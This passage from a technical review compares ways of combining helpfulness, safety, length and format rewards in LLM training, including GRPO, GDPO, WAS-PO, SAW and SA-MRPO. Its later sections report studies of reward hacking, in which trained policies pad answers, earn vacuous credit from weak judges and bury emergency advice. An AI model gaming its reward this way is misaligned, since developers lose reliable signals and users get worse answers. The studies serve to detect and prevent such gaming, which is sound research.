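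The last column uses the compressed harm score from earlier, $0.8 + 0.2s$, and the full instructions now get the highest reward. Doubling every safety score would not change the ranking, but adding a constant can, so a product needs a scorer whose zero means the response is unacceptable. Ordinary comparison models would be worse because they also give negative scores, and two negative scores multiply to a positive reward. In OpenAI's case, the content policy and the model that applies it determine what scores zero.

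The policy changed along with the reward. The old rules on illicit behavior depended on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new ones depend on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars but not a detailed procedure. A stated intention to cause harm overrides this test, and the model should then refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

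With a product, a high score on one principle can still partly make up for a low score on another. A response with helpfulness 1 and safety 0.5 gets the same reward as one with helpfulness 0.5 and safety 1. When either score is 0, the other has no effect, so a useless reply gains nothing from being safe. If every sampled response to a prompt contains a severe violation, all the rewards are 0 and training can't favor the least dangerous one.

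To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with safe-completions. They graded responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe responses were more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered alternatives instead of flatly refusing. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

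GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than those of o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. On prompts about biological risks, the harm was moderate or high in 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers and 43% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the training method.

Neither comparison tests whether multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because the safe-completion version also learned from different example responses and its reward gave credit for useful refusals. A weighted sum with the same examples and scorers might have done nearly as well, but Yuan and colleagues don't report one.

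### Training only where the principles agree

The last approach removes conflict from the training data. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair of responses reward-consistent if the preferred one scores higher on every objective. They found that 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 are not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness. For two existing multi-objective versions of DPO, they prove that adding the second objective doesn't oppose the gradient of the first if and only if the pair is reward-consistent.

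They began with a model trained to be harmless, then trained it for helpfulness on different parts of UltraFeedback. For the last row of the table, they made new pairs by sampling eight more responses to each prompt and looking for a consistent pair among them.

| Data for helpfulness training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
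| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Newly built consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Filtering the original data kept the model harmless but lost most of the helpfulness, which the researchers attribute partly to having fewer pairs. The new pairs recovered nearly all the helpfulness, but harmlessness still fell by six points, even though every pair was supposed to be free of conflict. That guarantee applies to the gradient on each training pair, and the reward models that select the pairs make mistakes. The harmlessness test consists of harmful requests, so it doesn't measure whether the model refuses too many harmless requests.

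The method needs no safety threshold, but it still uses weights. When Xu and colleagues train on all objectives at once, they choose the consistent pair with the largest gap in a weighted sum of the scores. Consistent pairs become harder to find as the number of objectives grows, and the researchers suggest relaxing the rule by adding 5% to 10% of inconsistent pairs or requiring agreement only between selected objectives.

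The filter discards the pairs that show how to trade one principle against another. The four lock replies form six pairs, and the only consistent one is the pair in which the locksmith reply beats the lecture on both scores. Training on that pair makes the lecture less likely relative to the locksmith reply, but the model doesn't learn from it whether to give a locked-out user the instructions, the locksmith's number or a refusal.

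## How training departs from the stated weights

Whether a developer adds the scores, multiplies them or sets a limit on one of them, the training algorithm turns the resulting rewards into advantages before the model learns from them. This step can change how much each principle counts. If the sampled responses all score the same on a principle, that principle has no effect on the update, whatever its weight.

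### Normalizing the sum or each reward

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and adds up each response's weighted scores. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals. The division keeps updates at a similar size across prompts, but it discards the size of the differences between responses.

*GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, gives an example with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and normalizing them within the group gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the other response passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. The paper's alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (also GDPO), normalizes each reward separately within the group, then multiplies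 by the weights and adds. Totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel a weight. Suppose two answers are both correct but only one is short enough. The short answer's advantage is +0.71 whether length has a weight of 1 or 0.01, because the weight multiplies both the standard deviation and the answer's difference from the mean reward. Weights affect GRPO's advantages only when at least two rewards vary within the group. GDPO applies the weights after normalizing, so a smaller weight reduces the advantage relative to those for other prompts in the batch.

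GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction, though. In one of the paper's examples, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. At equal weights GDPO does too, because each response's two normalized rewards are nonzero but exact opposites, so they cancel. The paper says that GDPO's advantages would not be zero in this case.

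Normalizing each reward also has a drawback. Suppose helpfulness and harm avoidance are weighted equally, and the model writes three replies to a user's request for a soup recipe. The scores are invented, and the last column omits the rescaling across the batch.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harm avoidance | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent recipe | 0.9 | 0.99 | **+0.78** | −0.35 |
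| Good recipe | 0.8 | 1.00 | +0.34 | **+0.90** |
| Vague recipe | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.13 | −0.54 |

GDPO makes the excellent recipe less likely because of a 0.01 difference in harm avoidance. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that, on each prompt, GDPO in effect replaces the weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ among the responses to that prompt. With yes-or-no rewards and four responses, $\sigma_k$ is always about 0.50 or 0.58 when it isn't zero, so the weights hardly change relative to one another. With graded scores, such as those from most reward models, they can change a great deal.

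### What GDPO gained on tool calling

The NVIDIA team trained two small models to call external tools, such as a weather service. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured how well the calls matched the correct ones, and the other was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The team tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and averaged the results over five training runs.

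| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | **32.8%** | **80.7%** |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | **40.9%** | **82.2%** |

The paper attributes the improvement to finer distinctions between responses. But the version without the division also separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, and the model trained with it never learned the format. This is a problem for the paper's explanation, although the paper notes that this version adds few distinctions in larger groups. A difference in scale may explain part of the result. In a plain sum, moving from the worst to the best score adds six times as much for correctness as for format.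 Normalizing each reward removes most of that imbalance and so gives format a larger effective weight.

GDPO's advantage over GRPO also isn't consistent. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on the same kind of task and tested them on a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on the smaller model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower on the larger one (35.6% against 36.3%). In NVIDIA's coding experiment with three rewards, models trained with the two algorithms passed about the same number of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer over-long answers and fewer programs that crashed.

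### Lowering a weight and seeing little change

NVIDIA's mathematics experiments are the most direct test of whether weights work. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, which reasons at length before answering, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. They fixed the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length. AIME is a hard 30-problem competition, and the averages also cover four other mathematics tests.

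| Algorithm | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
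| GDPO | 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |

Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers ran too long. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase, and even then more than 95% of answers stayed within the limit. Small differences in the table mean little because the team sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem, which makes 0.8% four answers and 1.5% seven.

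Lowering the length weight has less effect than one might expect because the ratio between the weights matters only on problems where the long answers are right and the short ones wrong. On those problems, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one at equal weights, and lowering the length weight favors the correct answer. If the sampled answers are all wrong or all correct, the short ones get a positive advantage however small the length weight is. Under GRPO, this advantage is the same size at every weight. Under GDPO, it shrinks with the weight, but the correctness reward does not offset it.

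The team then gave the length reward only to correct answers. All wrong answers now score 0, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 1 plus the length weight.

| Algorithm | Length weight | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 70.0% | 14.6% |
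| GRPO | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% | 17.1% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO | 0.75 | 56.0% | 31.9% | 70.4% | 12.1% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 57.7% | 32.1% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

When the length reward was given only to correct answers, GDPO's accuracy on AIME at equal weights rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. No weight on the ordinary length reward came close to that accuracy. The emergency example needed a similar condition, which would credit brevity only when a reply tells the user to call an ambulance. The condition also means that a short answer gains 2 points by being right instead of 1, so part of the improvement may come from a heavier weight on correctness.

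The paper concludes that the weights become more predictable once the length reward has this condition. The GRPO results fit that conclusion, since the share of over-long answers on AIME rises in steps from 29% to 51% as the weight falls. Under GDPO, the share jumps from 12% to 32% at the first reduction and then hardly changes, while accuracy on AIME doesn't improve. A developer who wanted 20% of answers over the limit would have to search for a weight between 0.75 and 1.0.

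### Why one reward improves before the others

With both algorithms, a smaller DeepSeek model reached a nearly full score for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

A reward can train the model only if the sampled responses score differently on it. If half of a model's answers are short enough, almost every group of 16 contains both short and long ones. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups contain no correct answer, and the correctness reward has no effect on the updates from those groups. Writing less requires much the same change on every problem, so the updates from different prompts reinforce each other, whereas learning to solve a geometry problem may not help with one in number theory.

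A format or length reward isn't always easier to learn than correctness. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the format score stayed near zero until correctness leveled off after 25 to 30 steps. In NVIDIA's tests, the smaller model used the right format 4.7% of the time before training. At that rate, 82% of groups of four responses contain no correctly formatted response. The correctness reward gives partial credit for choosing the right tool or naming a parameter, so responses differ on it from the start.

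Harm avoidance could likewise be the easy principle to satisfy, since flat refusals are easier to learn than useful answers, as Bai and colleagues noted. If the pattern in the length experiments also applies to harm avoidance, halving its weight might do little to reduce over-refusal. Rewarding harm avoidance only when a reply is also useful might reduce it more, but none of these experiments tested that.

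### When rewards rise and fall together

Correlation between rewards also affects what the training signal contains. If each reward is normalized to a variance of 1, the covariance between the weighted total and reward $k$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{total}, A_k) = w_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

where $A_k$ is the normalized reward and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$. With weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the covariances are $1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1.15$ and $0.3 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The developer gave the main reward more than three times the weight, but responses with a high total tend to be good on both. If the correlation is −0.5 instead, the covariances are 0.85 and −0.2. Responses that do better on the lighter reward then tend to get lower advantages, even though its weight is positive.

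Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 are an extreme case, with a correlation of 0.94. With NVIDIA's training weights of 0.65 and 0.80, and the other attributes left out, their covariances with the combined reward are 1.40 and 1.41. Moving all the weight to helpfulness would change these to 1.45 and 1.36. As long as the sampled responses show the same correlation, how a developer divides the weight between the two attributes hardly matters. Their combined weight against a third attribute still does.

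The correlation between the rewards doesn't change their exchange rate. With weights of 1 and 0.3, one unit of the lighter reward still makes up for 0.3 units of the main one. The covariance only measures how each reward varies with the total across the responses the model produces. A heavy weight on the main reward can therefore improve the lighter one, without any more weight on it, when the two rise together, and damage it when they conflict.

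Olaleye and colleagues measured how much of the training signal comes from this overlap in their own tool-calling runs. When each reward was normalized across the batch, the terms shared between rewards accounted for 34% of the total's variance with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. Like NVIDIA, they gave the format, length and structure rewards only when the accuracy reward was above zero. This condition stops an easy reward from dominating, but it also produced most of the correlation between the rewards, which makes them harder to weight separately.

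### Removing the correlation

Their remedy, WAS-PO, whitens the rewards before adding them. Whitening transforms correlated rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. WAS-PO then applies the developer's weights to these components. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations and $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights, this gives the normalized rewards weights of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{w}$.

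In the example with weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5, the new weights are about 1.03 and 0.04. The lighter reward has almost no weight left because the component that stands for the main reward already includes most of what the two share. For two rewards with weights $a > b > 0$, the lighter reward's new weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 here. At a correlation of 0.98, the new weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes responses for something the developer asked for.

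This happened in an experiment on grade-school mathematics. The main reward was for a correct answer, and a second reward, with a weight of 0.3, was for a correct answer in the requested format. The correlation between the two was about 0.98 near the start. Under WAS-PO, the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The model could easily drop the format without losing accuracy, because the program that checked answers also accepted the last number in the response. WAS-PO also updates its estimate of the correlation slowly. By step 50 the true correlation had fallen to about 0.41, low enough that whitening would no longer reverse the reward, but the running estimate was still too high.

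On tool calling, whitening did better in training than on new prompts. Training reward is the weighted total averaged over training, so it can't be compared across rows. Held-out accuracy ranges from 0 to 1.

| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | **0.986** | 0.985 | 0.970 | **0.479** | 0.474 | 0.457 |
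| Also length | 1.013 | 1.089 | **1.130** | 0.397 | **0.446** | 0.438 |
| Also structure | 1.116 | 1.257 | **1.306** | **0.519** | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO earned more training reward than GDPO in all seven paired runs with three rewards and all three with four. Its held-out accuracy was slightly lower than GDPO's with three rewards, a difference well within the noise, and 0.03 lower with four, where only two runs have scores. With four rewards, GRPO had the lowest training reward and the highest held-out accuracy. The experiment can't isolate the effect of whitening, because WAS-PO also normalizes rewards across the batch instead of within each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues tested this change without whitening only in the two-reward setting. They don't recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy.

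Correlation between rewards may not need correcting. If a weight sets how much a point on a reward is worth, the weighted sum of raw rewards is already the right objective, and the correlation is just a property of the responses. The locksmith reply is both helpful and fairly safe, and a developer who cares about both principles should want it to earn credit for both. Correcting makes more sense when two scores measure the same thing, as helpfulness and correctness nearly do in HelpSteer2. A correlation matrix looks the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which one applies. Merging near-duplicate scores, which Olaleye and colleagues also suggest, is safer than whitening them.

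### Changing the weights during training

Other researchers accept that rewards improve at different speeds and adjust the weights during training. Their methods differ mainly in the signal that triggers a change.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods for adjusting the reward during training, motivated partly by the familiar objection that fixed weights miss concave parts of the Pareto front. The hypervolume method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor from 0.5 to 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model achieves a combination of scores that no earlier version matched. This makes updates larger without favoring any principle. In standard GRPO, the factor should cancel out when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so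 the improvements the paper reports with GRPO probably have another cause. With REINFORCE, which doesn't divide in this way, the method did better than fixed weights on all three objectives in two of three settings.

Lu and colleagues' gradient method changes the objectives' weights during training and doesn't require stated preferences. For each objective it computes the gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to improve that objective. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, all checked by simple rules. The weight on conciseness soon fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy (83.6%) and used 650 tokens per answer instead of 831.

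That rule could be dangerous when principles conflict. With two objectives, each gradient agrees with the other to the same degree, so the objective with the larger gradient gains weight. With three, an objective that opposes the other two tends to lose weight, which could easily happen to a harm-avoidance reward trained alongside rewards for helpfulness and detail.

He et al. avoid computing separate gradients because doing so made each training step take 159% to 189% longer in their tests. Their method, SAW, weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its average across the batch, and adds less than 3% to the time. Suppose 95% of responses pass a format check and 20% are correct. The ratios are 0.23 and 2, so format gets about a tenth of the weight and correctness about nine tenths. He et al. argue that once almost every response passes a check, the remaining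 differences are mostly noise. They acknowledge that the ratio also depends on where a scale starts. Adding a positive constant to every harm score reduces the weight on harm without changing the differences between responses.

SA-MRPO (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*) lowers the weight on each reward as its average approaches the maximum. It multiplies each stated weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the batch's average reward, rescaled so that the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\gamma$ is 0.75 and both stated weights are 1, a correctness reward at $s = 0.4$ gets a weight of 0.68, and a length reward at $s = 0.95$ gets 0.11.

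| Method | What gives a reward more weight | The developer's stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume method | Nothing; the whole reward is larger after progress | Unchanged |
| Gradient method | A large gradient that agrees with the others | Not used |
| SAW | A large spread relative to the average | Optional multipliers |
| SA-MRPO | Distance from the maximum score | Multipliers |

Wang and colleagues compared several methods for training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with rewards for correctness and brevity. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and the spread between training runs. DVAO adjusts weights according to each reward's variance, GD²PO reduces conflicts between the advantages from different rewards, and the Focal method estimates how close each criterion is to its limit.

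| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GD²PO | 39.5 ± 0.8 | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0 ± 2.2 | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
| Focal, adapted | 45.3 ± 2.7 | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | **49.9 ± 2.1** | 856 |

SA-MRPO is the only method whose average exceeds the untrained model's, and that average hides a large loss on AIME, from 50.0% to 28.3%. Its lead over SAW is about the size of the spread between runs, and each method had only two or three runs. The gap to GDPO is larger, but SA-MRPO's answers are also 76% longer. Some of that gap is therefore a different trade-off between accuracy and length, which a lower fixed weight on length might also have produced. The comparison doesn't include GDPO with such a weight. (GRPO's answers were nearly as long as SA-MRPO's and far less accurate, so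 length can't explain everything.)

In other tests, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them. Each setting had only one training run. SAW's gains on tool calling were smaller still. It raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% on the smaller model and from 36.3% to 36.4% on the larger one. SAW also raised GRPO's score for summarizing Reddit posts from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20, but the same language model supplied the training rewards and judged the results.

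### Whether an adjusted weight still states a priority

The evidence for all these methods, including GDPO, comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Except in the experiments on Reddit summaries, simple rules score the outputs for correct answers or tool calls, length, format, clarity, or code that runs. None of the experiments weighs helpfulness against harm avoidance with learned reward models, and some of the methods would need changes for that use. For example, SA-MRPO requires scores with a known maximum, which those of an ordinary comparison model don't have.

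Reducing the weight on length and format makes sense once the model has learned the rule. A developer who asks for answers under 4,000 tokens doesn't want the model to keep sacrificing correctness to raise compliance from 99% to 100%. Harm avoidance is different because the last 1% may contain the responses the developer most wants to prevent.

Suppose responses average 0.98 on harm avoidance and 0.6 on helpfulness, with equal stated weights. One response is 2 standard deviations above its group's average on harm avoidance and half a standard deviation below it on helpfulness. GDPO gives it an advantage of $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ before rescaling. With $\gamma = 0.75$, SA-MRPO reduces the weights to 0.053 and 0.503, so the advantage becomes $0.106 - 0.251 = -0.145$, and training makes the much safer response less likely. If average harm avoidance then falls, its weight rises again, but the developer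 has not said how far the average may fall. The multiplier in *Safe RLHF* also changes during training, but it does so to enforce a limit the developer has chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no constraint to protect what the model has already learned.

Stated weights also stop matching the weights used in training when a method multiplies them by another factor. A developer using SAW might give harm avoidance three times the weight of helpfulness. If 99% of responses pass the harm check and half pass the helpfulness check, SAW multiplies the harm avoidance weight by about 0.1 and the helpfulness weight by about 1, so helpfulness ends up with more than three times the weight of harm avoidance. This ratio changes with the pass rates, and nobody has approved any of its values.

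The developer still chooses a trade-off, but does so by setting $\gamma$. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising $\gamma$ from 0.75 to 1 increased average correctness from 0.533 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899, much as a smaller weight on length might have done. But a $\gamma$ of 0.75 is even harder to interpret in terms of principles than a weight of 0.75. A developer using such a method could let it adjust the rewards for length and format, keep the weight on harm avoidance fixed, and record the weights that training applies at each step.

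## How a model exploits the weakest terms of a combined reward

A policy may raise its reward without writing better responses, even if the developer chooses sensible weights and the training algorithm applies them faithfully. It gains points wherever they are easiest to gain, and the total doesn't show which terms they came from. A combined reward can be weak in three ways: the judge may score a term wrongly, a term may be far easier to satisfy than others with a similar weight, or a quality that matters may have no term.

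A policy could exploit the rubric for the locked-out user in all three ways. A careless judge might accept "there are legal options in your area" as naming a lawful way back in. A stock sentence about carrying an ID card earns the 3 points for proof of residence on every such request. And the rubric doesn't penalize a reply for putting two pages of background on locks before the locksmith's number.

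In 2026, several groups measured these weaknesses in models trained on rubrics. Rubrics suit this work because the judge records a separate verdict on each criterion.

### When the judge credits the wrong responses

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the responses with the same rubrics but did not influence training. On the original model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed with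 it on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If a policy gains credit on criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects only the 5-point credit, the rate is 50%.

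Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise as the smaller one when trained on medicine with the weak judge.

The rise is more informative than the level, because a judge that errs at random also produces new false credits between any two checks. Even the rise is partly ambiguous, because the rate also goes up when a policy runs out of real improvements while false credits continue. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge improved until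 the end.

GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each of the 53,447 false credits, and Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited a point that the response never stated or never backed up. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

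Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, study the most blatant of these errors, which they call vacuous credit. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

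One test of how common this is used 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 deleted whatever the criterion required and kept the general statements around it. Two judges then graded the edited responses. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Some of the original credits were probably wrong already, so these figures apply to responses that training rewards, and the judges may treat ordinary text differently.

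In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.1, where an average would give 0.6. Their method also rewrites vague criteria during training and shifts weight toward the kinds of criteria the policy keeps failing, within limits that keep an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, and freezing the criteria and their weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from a single training run.

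### Qualities that no criterion measures

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

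The HealthBench score had kept rising during this same run. A better score on someone else's rubric is therefore weak evidence of better answers, at least when that rubric also consists mostly of things to include. The judges without rubrics are language models too and could be wrong, but such judges usually err in favor of long answers, so their verdict against the longer ones is more credible.

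The researchers looked for an explanation in a sample of 500 rubrics, where 90.2% of the total weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on checking that claims are true or that something undesirable is absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also got longer and contained more false claims. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but can hardly list all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

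These are correlations, and each setting had one training run. The strong judge also reduced the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

A developer can look for gaps before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write bad answers that meet every criterion and another revise the rubric until those answers fail. They distinguish omitted criteria from vague ones. A rubric that requires only the capital of France omits a criterion if it gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. A criterion that requires a definition of convergence is too vague if it doesn't specify what a correct definition contains, because a wrong one can then get full marks. After up to seven rounds of attack and repair, the rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time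 on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

### Criteria that are cheap to satisfy

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when some criteria are harder than others. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria. The reward was the usual weighted sum of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, divided by the total positive weight. They ran the training three times and used different judges for training and testing.

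Responses to HealthBench conversations received two scores, each out of 100. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

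Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against wordy referrals that could distract the user from seeking care.

The size of the measured drop in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main test judge, measured a drop of 28 points, while a judge from the same family as the training judge measured 8. Comparisons without a rubric also favored the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose its answer in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

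The paper's explanation starts from the expected reward. If $p_i$ is the chance that the policy meets criterion $i$, and all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising any $p_i$ by 0.1 adds $0.1\,w_i/\sum_i w_i$ to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. Suppose one criterion asks for the right decision about emergency care and another, with the same weight, asks for a reminder to drink water. If the same amount of training could raise $p_i$ from 0.3 to 0.35 for the first or from 0.3 to 0.9 for the second, learning the reminder would increase the reward twelve times as much. The policy therefore learns the reminder first, just as it learns to keep answers short before it learns to make them correct.

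That explains why the policy adds material that is easy to produce, but not why appropriateness falls below the untrained model's, since the right decision still earns its points. The additions themselves must lower the score, and the evidence suggests they do so by making the decision hard to find. The more lenient judge passed the answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 28% of all the physicians' criteria before training and on about 45% after. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 first appears after more than 2,000 characters.

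### Testing the reward on edited answers

A developer can detect this incentive without training anything. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and recorded how the reward changed. A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised the reward by 1.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so changes of about that size are noise.

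Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. If the two effects add up, an answer that drops that recommendation and names one more item gains 6.4 points. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need changed the reward by only 0.3.

Omitting the key advice lowers the score only slightly because it is one of thirty criteria, and many answers may not have included it anyway. Giving critical criteria more weight seems like the natural fix.

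### What changing the weights did

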